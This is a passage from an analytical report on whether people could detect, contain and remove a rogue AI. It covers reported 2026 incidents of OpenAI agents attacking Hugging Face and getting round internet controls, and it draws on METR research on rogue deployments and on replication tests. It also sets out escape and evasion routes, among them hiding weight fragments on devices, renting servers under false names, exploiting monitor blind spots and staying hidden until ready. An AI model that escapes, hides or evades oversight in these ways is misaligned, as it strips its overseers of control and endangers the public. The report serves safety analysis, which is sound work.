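OpenAI has shown that it will accept some of these costs even when no law requires it to. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also moved staff to security and alignment, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI describes the cost and the delay to its research as significant.

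OpenAI went further in September, pausing training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got round its internet controls during training, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This last decision is the most encouraging, because the company gave up a product based on its own tests.

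The company was much less cautious before the attack became public. It let the test continue in June, and on 7 July it resumed cyber tests while the leaders in charge still didn't know about the message board.

The two records are relevant to different situations. The long pauses came after an attack on another company that had drawn worldwide attention, when stopping was probably also the best way to protect OpenAI's reputation. In June and early July, the evidence was ambiguous and nobody outside was watching. A response to an AI that hides would have to start from evidence like that, so the early decisions are a better guide to R than the later pauses. However, one lasting stop in three alerts is very little evidence. Even if the alerts were independent, that result would be compatible with any chance of stopping from 1% to 91% per alert.

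The decision to restart deserves as much scrutiny as the decision to stop. Before 7 July, a reviewer with no stake in the test results could have asked how the agents had become administrators and what they had been using the server for. The reviewer could have found much of the answer in the on-call staff's findings of 27 June. An estimator can ask whether a company requires answers to such questions before it restarts, and whether the person who approves the restart loses anything by refusing.

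### Whether a warning shot improves the next response

OpenAI itself calls the attack a "warning shot", a harmful but survivable incident that shows people a larger danger. Many people who worry about AI have hoped that such an incident would prompt action. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) recalls that some experts thought policymakers would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the American nuclear accident of 1979. Chatham House likewise thinks rapid progress on global rules may become possible only when a crisis creates a narrow opening.

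Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that a warning shot would help much. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), he compares AI with Covid-19. The pandemic killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, yet governments did not agree to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. AI has far more money behind it than that research does, so Soares expects coordination on AI to be even harder.

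One reply is that the pandemic was an unclear warning. Scientists still dispute whether it was connected to a laboratory, whereas OpenAI has published what its agents did and some of what they wrote. Another is that governments may act, but slowly. The US halted federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025, five years after the pandemic began. A useful response to an AI warning also doesn't need every government, because a handful of companies run the most capable models and each can change its own rules.

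The months since July fit this last reply best. OpenAI had new stop rules within about six weeks. Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted its part, but four months later the bill was still in committee. In September, the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate shutdown bill. Soares could also point out that the act would not cover the incident that prompted it, which shows that a warning can lead to a lot of activity that doesn't address the problem.

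A warning raises R only if people then improve faster than the AI does. If a warning halves the time each stage of the response takes, but the next AI also needs only half as long to reach the point of no return, the race formula gives the same R. People may also learn the wrong lesson from a warning. Those who survived a conspicuous AI may conclude that they can handle any AI, and developers who train away visible misbehaviour may be left with misbehaviour they can't see. After a warning, it seems reasonable to raise R for an institution that has changed its rules and rehearsed them, but not for one that has only held hearings.

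### Losing the power to refuse without an attack

Even an institution that is able and willing to act today may gradually lose that ability. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI ever attacks them. In the paper's account, companies serve people because they need workers and customers, and states do so because they need taxpayers and soldiers. People can therefore pressure both by withholding what they provide, but that pressure weakens if AI does the work, earns the income and staffs the security forces.

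Each step can make sense for whoever takes it. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI outcompetes one that doesn't, and a government that slows the change may fall behind its rivals. The effects reinforce each other, because companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence governments that no longer need those workers' taxes. People may eventually want to reverse the change and find that nobody with the power to do so has a reason to listen to them. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) makes the related point that slow changes can lead a society into a "state of vulnerability" in which a later failure does far more harm.

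Slow change of this kind is not part of U, but it lowers R for any later incident. In the earlier example, R against the 100-day AI was 0.63 when somebody had the power to act in 90% of cases. If dependence on AI reduced that to 50%, R would fall to 0.35, even with the same AI and the same alarms.

The argument assumes that people won't push back while they still can. Voters may object when they lose their jobs, and governments can keep key posts and skills in human hands if they choose to pay for it. The speed of the process is also very uncertain. In June 2026 the US government was still able to have two of the world's most capable models switched off, and the businesses that used them coped until Fable 5 returned on 1 July. An estimator could track how that changes by asking hospitals, banks and power companies each year how long they could run without AI, and checking their answers with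 a drill.

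## Judge whether an AI that has spread could still be removed

The longer a hospital or a bank can manage without AI, the longer responders can keep its systems offline while they search for copies of an unfriendly AI. Whether the search succeeds depends largely on where the copies are. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them all by ending its own workloads. No single company could stop every copy of an AI that had spread to strangers' computers in several countries.

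### What an escaped AI needs

To run, an AI needs its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and computers powerful enough to use them. It also needs electricity, money for whatever it can't steal, someone to repair the machines, and network access if its copies are to work together. The levels in this table are judgements.

| Need | Who could cut it off | When the AI could replace it |
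|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer before a theft, and afterwards the owner of each machine that holds a copy | Level 3, if it can train a successor |
| Computing power | Cloud companies and data-centre owners | Level 2 could rent or steal more, but only Level 4 could make chips |
| Money | Banks and payment companies | Level 2, through paid work or fraud |
| Network access | Internet providers and governments | Level 3 could find other routes, and Level 4 could build its own |
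| Electricity | Grid operators and site owners | Level 4, except at a few sites with their own generators |
| Maintenance | The people who do it, once they know whom they are working for | Level 4, with robots |

A Level 2 AI can make almost none of these things, but people might supply them without knowing they were helping an AI. If it rented servers under a false name, the technicians who replaced failed disks would not know who the customer was. Responders can cut off such an AI at many points if they can tell its account from everyone else's.

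Gruetzemacher points out that an AI could survive in one place with only part of the infrastructure it would need to function worldwide. Cutting the networks could therefore end a worldwide campaign but leave a working copy in a building with its own generator. An estimator should give separate probabilities for stopping the campaign and for removing every copy.

Weights are the hardest to take back, because deleting one copy leaves the others intact. Guarding them beforehand is much easier. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to weights. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and Meta had no publicly known rule of this kind in May 2026.

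### What tests of replication have found

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024), the first full analysis of the danger, considers an AI that copies itself across the world's computers and coordinates the copies over the internet. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI used a test suite called RepliBench to measure how close real models were to doing this. RepliBench divides replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting the weights out of the developer's systems, installing them on new computers, and staying there for a long time. The five leading models they tested posed no credible threat of replicating by themselves, but they succeeded at many of the component tasks.

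That combination offers only limited reassurance, because an AI's chance of completing a chain of tasks can rise suddenly as it improves at each one. If it succeeds at each of four steps half the time, it completes all four 6% of the time. At 80% per step, it completes them 41% of the time. The models in this test are also old, and the Zero Energy results suggest that newer ones are far better at breaking into machines, though the results don't show that these models could stay on the machines afterward.

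For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and examined whether they could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The report concluded that the models plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the agents could not have hidden a sizeable deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

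Starting a deployment is fairly easy because an agent often has the same access to computers as the employee it works for. Keeping it running is much harder because, as 80,000 Hours explains, the agent has to get a long series of steps right, and investigators can compare its transcripts with cloud records and bills. The models tested were poor at choosing a strategy. METR researcher David Rein described 16 plans that would defeat Anthropic's monitoring and 16 that would not, and the company's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. The models were also bad at earning money. When METR gave Claude Opus 4.7 $5,000 and four days of internet access, it made nothing in any of its four runs.

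Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model. He estimated that if a real one tried to do anything substantial, the company would catch it within a few days, or at most weeks, and could then reverse most of what it had done. R depends heavily on how long detection takes. Against an AI that needs 10 days, the chance of detecting it in time is 77% if detection takes three days on average, and 32% if it takes three weeks. OpenAI took 11.5 days in July to notice agents that hardly hid, so the lower end of Rein's range looks optimistic for other companies.

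The companies took part in METR's study voluntarily, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing. They could also remove confidential details, though METR says it disclosed any removal that was important to its conclusions. A bigger limitation is that METR studied the models of February and March 2026 and expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents worked together for days, a larger group than METR's word "small" suggests, but OpenAI removed them once it made removing them a priority.

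Responders also had the greatest advantage in both cases, because one company owned the machines and could read the records. If a rogue deployment ran on servers rented from five companies in five countries, each company would hold only some of the evidence, and it's possible that none would know it was part of something larger. METR's finding that a determined company could shut down a rogue deployment is therefore little evidence that anyone could remove an AI that has left the company.

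### How far computer worms are a guide

The nearest precedent for an AI on strangers' machines is the computer worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. SQL Slammer, released in January 2003, doubled its number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds at first and reached most of the vulnerable ones within about ten minutes, too fast for anyone to stop it by hand. But Slammer existed only in a computer's working memory, so owners could remove it by restarting the machine and installing a patch.

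Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, spread more slowly and was much harder to remove. It infected millions of computers. A coalition of companies and researchers largely contained it by blocking most of the internet addresses through which its makers could have sent it instructions, and it did far less damage than many had feared. But the coalition could not eradicate the worm, which remained on large numbers of machines for years. Microsoft had published a patch before Conficker appeared, but many owners never installed it.

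An AI would be harder to spread than either worm. Slammer was 376 bytes long, while the weights of a large model might take up a terabyte, which takes about 22 hours to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. Large models also need specialised chips that most homes and offices don't have, so such an AI has fewer places to hide. Each copy also uses enough electricity and computing time for someone to notice the bill.

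However, a patch stops a worm because the worm can use only the weaknesses its author knew about, while an AI might find another weakness, as OpenAI's agents did about a day after the company resumed testing on its rebuilt server. An AI could also pay people to host it. And if dangerous abilities fit into smaller models, defenders would lose the advantage that the AI's size gives them. Gruetzemacher describes a swarm of modestly capable agents on cloud servers and consumer devices that people would struggle to eradicate because it is everywhere and keeps adapting.

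### Three classes of containment

Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Class 0 affects at most a single data centre, for example by isolating a system or using another AI against it. Class 1 shuts down groups of data centres, parts of the network or fleets of robots. Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as power and production. Responders should move to a higher class only when the incident threatens about as much harm as the measures would cause.

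He expects a large gap between Class 0 and Class 1. An AI that has escaped its first data centre is unlikely to have reached only two or three others, so responders who fail to contain it in the first may have to go straight from isolating one building to restricting a country's networks. This makes early containment even more valuable than the race formula implies, because a late response is far more disruptive as well as less likely to work.

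The right class of measures also depends on how deeply the AI has become embedded. Class 1 measures assume that the AI depends on machines the authorities can reach. That assumption is reasonable for a capable AI that has just escaped and still runs in a known data centre, but not for the swarm on consumer devices, even though the swarm is less capable. An estimator who considers only capability will put R too high for an AI like this.

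Halting computers in an emergency would be easier if chips needed permission to run. Axios describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that stop working without a valid operating licence. Such a system could let the authorities cut off an AI's computing power without having to find the AI. If each chip had to renew its licence weekly, it would run for another three and a half days on average after the authorities stopped renewing it. With daily renewal, the average would fall to 12 hours.

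Versions of the technology already exist, but they would need much better protection against tampering, and countries would have to agree to put them in all advanced chips. Chips already in use without the mechanism would keep running. Refusing every licence would also stop the responders' own AI, so they would need a way to exempt the machines they trusted.

### RAND's three options of last resort

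If an AI had already spread worldwide, a government might consider acting everywhere at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice.

| Option | Feasibility | Harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-altitude electromagnetic pulse | Needs many nuclear explosions, with unknown effects on shielded computers | Wrecked power grids and a risk of nuclear war | Probably not viable |
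| Global internet shutdown | Partial disruption is possible, a complete shutdown is not | Severe disruption to finance, public safety and infrastructure | Could slow an AI but not remove it |
| Specialised AI | Nobody has built it | It might itself escape control | More targeted, but speculative |

The first option is to explode nuclear warheads in space, creating an electromagnetic pulse that would damage electronics on the ground. A pulse at full strength would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal walls cuts the field's strength tenfold, and data centres may have similar shielding. Each explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land about 150, with pauses between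 them for the atmosphere to recover.

Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Even without a war, people might lose the power and communications needed to fight what remained of the AI. Vermeer points out that if responders knew where the AI was, cutting the power to the data centre would be better. The pulse is therefore worth considering only when they don't know where the AI is, which is also when they can be least sure that the pulse would work.

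Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet: attacking the systems that route traffic, disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting cables and exchanges. Attacking the routing systems would require control of nearly all the largest network companies, many of which are outside the United States. The directory looks easier to disable, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States. But most lookups would still work for about a day, because other computers keep copies of the directory's records. A capable AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.

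The internet has more than 1,000 exchanges and hundreds of undersea cables, too many to disconnect in any useful time. But Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. That might help a lot against an AI that is still multiplying. In the earlier example, responders who could remove 1,000 copies a day lost to 12,800 copies that doubled every two days. If a partial shutdown stretched the doubling time to ten days, the AI would add only about 890 copies a day and the responders would slowly win. But the responders use the internet too, and if losing it halved the number of copies they could remove, they would lose again.

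The third option comes in two forms. "Digital vermin" would be simple programs that multiply on the same computers as the AI and use up the processing time it needs. A "hunter/killer" would follow the AI from machine to machine and delete it. Vermeer wants these to be narrow tools with little or no ability to act on their own, but Gruetzemacher thinks a hunter would probably have to be as unconstrained as the AI it hunts. If so, a hunter good enough to succeed would be a second AI that people might have to stop. Gruetzemacher also thinks these tools would be more useful for eradication than for containment, because they wouldn't immediately cut off what the AI depends on.

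Vermeer concludes that none of the existing options is likely to be reliable, which makes preventing such a situation even more important. This is good evidence that governments shouldn't count on stopping such an AI at the last minute, but it isn't an estimate of R in general. The paper covers an AI that may be able to survive without human maintainers, which would put it at or close to Level 4. It also deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres. At Level 2 or 3, people still run the power stations, and local measures may be enough.

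### Removing what containment leaves behind

A contained AI may start running again when people restore power or networks, and it could prepare for that moment. Gruetzemacher imagines one that hides pieces of itself on many ordinary devices, along with a small program that reassembles them once the news suggests that the emergency is over.

Silence is therefore weak evidence that the AI has gone. Suppose responders think there is a 30% chance that a copy survives, and their search would find a surviving copy 80% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 8%. But if the AI hides so well that the search would find it only 30% of the time, the chance after finding nothing is still about 23%. Responders would face the same pressure to restore services in either case, and it would grow each day they saw no sign of the AI.

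Responders can reduce the risk by restoring services in stages. Gruetzemacher suggests that data centres restart in a "safe mode" for diagnosis until someone has verified that the threat is gone. People could also restore power first and leave the networks off, so that any copy that started running again would be isolated. The surest method is to replace the affected computers and network equipment. He doubts that anyone would do this unless the incident had already come close to an existential catastrophe, which seems right given the cost.

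All this applies to an AI that works against its responders. In an accident where harmless systems drive each other out of control, breaking the connection between them may be enough. But responders may not know at first which kind of incident they face, and a quick restart, which is sensible after an accident, would give a hidden AI what it needs.

### Whether a few surviving copies could still win

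Pessimists can argue that eradication has to be perfect, because a single copy of the weights is enough to start again. Software doesn't age, and the AI wouldn't give up. People would have to keep looking for as long as a copy might survive, because the AI would need to succeed only once. If 100 copies survived and their number doubled every month, there would be a million in a little over 13 months.

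Optimists reply that other AI models would also improve during those 13 months. Survivors would have to rent or steal every computer they used, while companies and governments could run millions of copies of other models openly. If the length of task that leading models can handle kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about 13-fold over the same period. Survivors could keep up only by training better versions of themselves, which takes the large computing clusters that are hardest to hide. Since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months on cyber tasks, many other models would soon match even a stolen model that started far ahead.

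This reply works well if the AI has to outgrow its opponents, but much less well if a small group could win with a single weapon. Gruetzemacher notes that extreme scenarios commonly involve technologies such as engineered pathogens, and designing one might not take many copies. An AI that still needed people to run its power stations would lose their support by killing them, but an unfriendly AI might not care about surviving. To make the weapon, the AI would also need a laboratory and people or machines to do the physical work. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to monitor the equipment for making such weapons, which would also help against human terrorists.

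Unless the leading models share the flaw that made the AI unfriendly, the optimists seem to have the better case at Level 2, because surviving copies could neither improve themselves nor win quickly. At Level 3 the question is open. Suppose that containment succeeds 80% of the time, copies survive in half of those cases, and the survivors later defeat people 10% of the time at Level 2 and 50% of the time at Level 3. R is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.1), or 0.76, at Level 2, and 0.60 at Level 3. The percentages are invented, but they show that surviving copies greatly reduce R only if they have a good chance of winning later. A Level 4 AI could supply all its own needs, so delay would no longer favor the responders.

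### How resilience makes containment cheaper

Responders are more likely to cut the power or the networks if people can live without them for a while. Gruetzemacher calls this ability resilience to containment, and prioritizes food, medicines and electricity. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but he says no state has acted on their findings.

Resilience can make a response faster as well as less harmful. If a shutdown would do a fifth as much harm as the AI would do unstopped, officials should act once they are 20% sure that the threat is real. If stockpiles and backups cut the shutdown's harm to a twentieth of the AI's, they can act at 5%. Suppose each day of investigation doubles the odds that the threat is real. Officials will then reach 5% about two and a quarter days before 20%, so a decision that would have taken three days takes 18 hours. Against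 an AI that needs 10 days, that would raise the chance of deciding in time from 77% to 93%.

Gruetzemacher also wants to protect the means of containment. Robots could require regular authorisation from a system that people control, through a check built into their hardware. Every large power station could have a physical shutdown that no hacker can override. These measures are meant to rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent AI can't get round, so that people don't have to outsmart it. They would hold an AI at Level 3 when it might otherwise reach Level 4.

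It is uncertain how much protection would be enough, because an AI that can't break through a defence may still persuade someone to let it in. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that such protection could have unusually broad benefits, because defences that could stop a superintelligent AI from doing harm would work just as well if a rogue state or a company had ordered the attack. Preventing AI from becoming unfriendly does not protect against an AI that obeys someone with harmful aims.

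Governments may be reluctant to pay for protection against an event that might never happen, but smaller AI accidents may give them a more ordinary reason to spend. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND paper, Jackson (2026) expects such accidents to be frequent, causing millions to billions of dollars of damage, and argues that countries that can absorb them may overtake rivals that adopted advanced AI first. If so, much of the spending would pay for itself even if no AI ever escaped.

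But some kinds of resilience also help the AI. Backup generators help a hospital get through a power cut, but they could also keep the AI running in a data centre. A government that wants to be able to cut the power should make sure people can also switch off the data centre's generators by hand.

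## Extend the estimate to AI more capable than its responders

Nobody has yet had to stop an AI that was more capable than the people responding to it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face barely hid, and OpenAI removed them within hours of understanding what they were doing. That incident is little evidence about R at Level 3, where an AI outperforms the best human teams, or at Level 4, where it no longer needs people. Estimates for these levels have to rely on indirect evidence: games with measured skill gaps, experiments in which weaker AI models guard stronger ones, and arguments about what intelligence can achieve. None of these gives R directly, but they show which beliefs separate someone who puts R at 50% from someone who puts it at 1%.

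### Skill gaps and handicaps in chess

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. If the stronger player has rating S and the weaker has rating W, the weaker player can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^((S − W)/400))

points per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. With a gap of 400 points the exponent is 1, so the expected score is 1/11, or about 9%. Each further 400 points makes the odds ten times worse. A gap of 800 points leaves about 1%, and a gap of 1,200 about 0.1%.

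If R followed this formula, it would fall quickly as AI improved but never reach zero. But the formula assumes both sides start with equal resources, and people would start with far more than an AI that had just turned against them, because they own the computers, power stations and weapons. Chess offers a way to measure such an advantage, because a strong player can give a weaker one odds by starting without a piece.

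*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses an estimate that a pawn is worth about 200 Elo points. On that basis, AlphaZero, a chess program rated around 3,500, would play at about 1,500 without its queen, and a grandmaster rated 2,500 should beat it easily. The Elo formula gives the grandmaster an expected score of 99.7%.

Games against Leela, an open-source chess program, allow a rough check. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* reports that an early version performed at about 1,800 on the playing site Lichess's rating scale when it started without its queen. It performed at about 2,250 when its opponent also started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026) later offered $300 to the first titled player rated above 2,500 to outscore it over 30 games at that second handicap. The challenge used faster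 games, which favour the machine, and the offer alone doesn't show how such a match would go. But Leela's developers now train networks for particular handicaps, so an advantage that is decisive against today's AI may be worth less against one that has learned to play at a disadvantage.

Time to think also makes a large difference. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares two sets of games in which Leela started without a rook. In blitz games of about three minutes a side, against grandmasters rated 2,714 on average, Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, for a performance rating of 2,909. In games of 90 minutes a side, it scored slightly less well against much weaker players, rated 2,166 on average, for a performance rating of 2,321. The extra time was therefore worth about 600 rating points to the human players. A player who would break even in a slow game could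 expect to score only about 3% in a fast one. Measures that slow an AI down may likewise raise R, both by giving responders more time to act and by improving their decisions.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the physicist and blogger titotal describes how to use a material advantage against Stockfish, another very strong program. A player with an extra queen starts with 39 points of material against 30, a lead of 30%. If both sides then lose their bishops and knights, the lead grows to 50% (27 points against 18), and the program has fewer pieces to set traps with. Responders could do something similar by shutting down every system they can manage without.

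But an AI may not compete as openly as a chess player must. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *When do brains beat brawn in chess* objects that a clever side with few resources would avoid an open fight and instead hide, make alliances, deceive people and gather resources in secret. In chess, both players see the whole board and no piece changes sides. The online results are also biased in Leela's favour, according to *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*. The games are good evidence that resources and time can make up for a large gap in skill, but they can't show how long people would keep those advantages against an opponent that recruits some people to its side. Nobody knows how many Elo points separate Level 2 from Level 3, either.

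### Weaker AI models guarding stronger ones

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured skill gaps in games that are closer to the real problem. In each game, a language model called the Guard tries to keep control and one called Houdini tries to defeat it. They used four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them.
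- In Debate, a judge hears two models argue opposite answers to a question and has to pick the right one.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects the program.
- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to prevent it. A third model narrates the events and decides whether it got out.

Engels and colleagues calculated two Elo ratings for each model, one as Guard and one as Houdini. They compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, to see how much general ability helps each side. They then estimated how often the Guard would succeed against a Houdini whose general rating was 400 points higher.

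| Game | Estimated success | Who gains from general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | Both, but Guards gain more |
| Debate | 51.7% | The judge |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Both, but Houdinis gain more |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Mainly Guards |

The figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The other three figures are close to the 9% that the chess formula gives for the same gap. This is largely a coincidence, because general ability helps more in some games than in others, and some games favour one side even when the players are equally capable.

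The estimates already assume that people organise the guarding as well as they can. A trusted model can guard one that is slightly more capable, which then guards the next, and so on. Every guard has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If a game favours the Guard by 400 points, the Guard has a 50% chance against a Houdini that is 400 points more capable. With two steps of 200 points instead, each would succeed 76% of the time, and both would succeed 58% of the time. In an even game, a single 400-point step succeeds 9% of the time, and two 200-point steps both succeed only 6% of the time. A chain of guards therefore helps only if the task already favours the Guard.

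Engels and colleagues point out that acting out an escape in a story is very different from escaping. They had to instruct the models to be hostile, and the backdoors the models wrote were often obvious to people. The more capable Houdinis were better at writing backdoors that worked, but no better at hiding them. The games also end when the Guard fails, whereas a real response may only be starting then. The results are a reason to distrust a single weaker overseer, but 10% is not an estimate of R at Level 3.

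The optimists get some support from the study's point that general ability stops helping once a player has mastered a game. Two superintelligent players of tic-tac-toe always draw, even if one is much more intelligent than the other. If some part of responding to an unfriendly AI works the same way, further intelligence won't help the AI there.

### An AI that hides until it is ready

Pessimists expect that an AI much more capable than people would avoid open conflict until it could no longer lose. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that such an AI would have a strong incentive to conceal its plans until a response was useless. By the time its operators noticed an escape, it might be running on stolen computers or in the data centre of a state that refused to switch it off. Yudkowsky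 and Soares also expect companies to explain away warnings. When models planned to steal their own weights, companies dismissed the incidents on the grounds that the model was too incompetent to succeed or the test too contrived.

If this is right, detection always comes after the point of no return, and R is close to zero however quickly people could act afterwards. How plausible this is depends on how many revealing things the AI has to do while people can still stop it. Suppose each has a 1% chance of exposing it. An AI that needs ten such acts will stay hidden 90% of the time, but one that needs 300 will stay hidden only 5% of the time. These figures assume the risks are independent. An AI that found a single blind spot and did everything inside it would be much less likely to be exposed, and Anthropic's monitor had such blind spots.

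Optimists can reply that weaker models will probably try to hide and fail before any model can hide well. OpenAI's agents tried and failed in July, and the company then paused some of its training and changed its rules, which counts against the claim that companies always explain warnings away. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that such changes may only teach later models to hide.

The two sides therefore disagree about whether AI learns to wait before it first tries to act. So far it has not, and METR found early in 2026 that models were poor at judging which plans would escape monitoring. That supports the optimists at Level 2 but not at Level 3, because an AI with such poor judgement would hardly outperform the best human teams.

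### The proof that containment is uncomputable

A second pessimistic argument relies on a mathematical proof. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no program can decide, for every possible program and input, whether running that program on that input will harm people. The proof builds on Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, in every case, whether another program will eventually stop or run forever.

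No perfect harm checker can exist, because it could be used to tell whether any given program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible. For any program, someone could write a new one that runs the original and then, if the original stops, does something harmful. The new program is harmful only if the original stops, so checking the new program for harm would reveal whether the original stops.

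To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program on any input. They call a machine containable if people can block it when it would do harm and let it run otherwise. Since nobody can always predict whether the machine would do harm, they conclude that nobody can compute how to contain it.

The proof implies much less about any particular AI. Roman Yampolskiy, who doubts that people can control advanced AI at all, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that it covers only arbitrary programs. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a research centre at Cambridge, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers similarly routinely predict what particular programs will do, and could design an AI that doesn't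 run arbitrary ones.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that if developers build an AI from verified parts and make sure it always stops after a limited number of steps, someone could in principle check everything it might do. In practice this could take far too long, because an input of only 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter that replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless one, but somebody would still have to write one that recognises harm.

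Alfonseca and colleagues reply that verification works only for restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, and that an AI able to help with epidemics or poverty must take the whole world as input. They are probably right that nobody will verify such an AI completely. But they accept that an approximate checker could make the error rate as small as one likes, though never zero. In an earlier version of the paper, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) observe that people use their phones without proof that an app won't start a nuclear war. They add that it isn't obvious whether the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

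The theorem matters even less for R, because responders don't need a perfect checker. They can accept some false alarms and stop an AI that might be harmless. They can cut the power to a data centre without predicting what its programs will do. The theorem therefore doesn't justify lowering R from 60% to 50%, though it is a good reason to reject a promise that an AI will never do harm.

### More attacks than responders can answer

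In cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, *requisite variety* is the principle that a controller needs enough different responses to handle the different disturbances it faces. For example, a system that can heat but not cool can't keep a house comfortable in both winter and summer. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* makes requisite variety one of its four conditions for control, and counts only responses that come in time and can reach the problem.

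An AI at Level 3 or 4 could devise attacks that nobody had prepared for. Suppose 1,000 attacks are possible and responders can stop 990 of them. They would stop 99% of attacks chosen at random, but an AI that knew which ten they couldn't stop would use only those. A response plan that works well against accidents may therefore fail completely against an intelligent opponent.

However, people don't need a separate answer to every attack, because one measure can defeat many. An AI confined to one data centre may have a million plans, but they all fail if the power goes off. People can also reduce the number of possible attacks beforehand, for example by keeping a power station's controls off the internet. The outcome depends mainly on whether any attack would survive the broadest measures responders are willing to use, which is much more likely at Level 4 than at Level 3.

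### Limits that intelligence cannot remove

Even a superintelligent AI would have to obey the laws of physics and mathematics. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, a summary of their 2025 RAND report, Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose building defences on those limits. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, trying to exchange a message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. Each time AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob add a defence. They move their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals, and switch to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Finally, they use a *one-time pad*.

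A one-time pad combines the message with a random key of the same length, which the sender and receiver never use again. Someone who intercepts an eight-letter message learns only that it has eight letters. Each of the roughly 209 billion possible combinations of eight letters is as likely as it was before, so greater intelligence doesn't help. Ordinary encryption is weaker in principle, because it relies on an attacker needing too much time to break it. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would take around 10⁵¹ years to find a typical 256-bit key, unless there is a shortcut, and nobody has proved that there isn't one.

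AIvan could also try to persuade Alice to reveal the message. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and that a failed attempt may expose the AI. They recommend requiring several people to approve anything dangerous. If an AI has a 30% chance of persuading each of three officials, and the chances are independent, its chance of persuading all three is less than 3%. But if it uses one forged order that will convince either all three or none, the chance is still 30%.

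The obvious weakness of this approach is that each safeguard covers only some threats. A one-time pad can keep a message secret, but it can't stop an engineered disease. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, reached machines at an Iranian nuclear plant even though they had no internet connection, probably because someone carried it in on a USB stick. Protecting every system that an AI could turn against people might also take decades. Vermeer and Heitzenrater present reliable safeguards as a hypothesis and don't claim that a perfect defence is possible. They expect the safeguards mainly to slow an AI down and make it easier to detect.

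The proposal is most convincing when applied to the response itself. A government could protect a few emergency communication lines and the manual switches at its largest data centres, even though it can't secure a whole country against a superintelligence. That would raise R at Level 3, where cutting the power still works.

### A plan that has to work the first time

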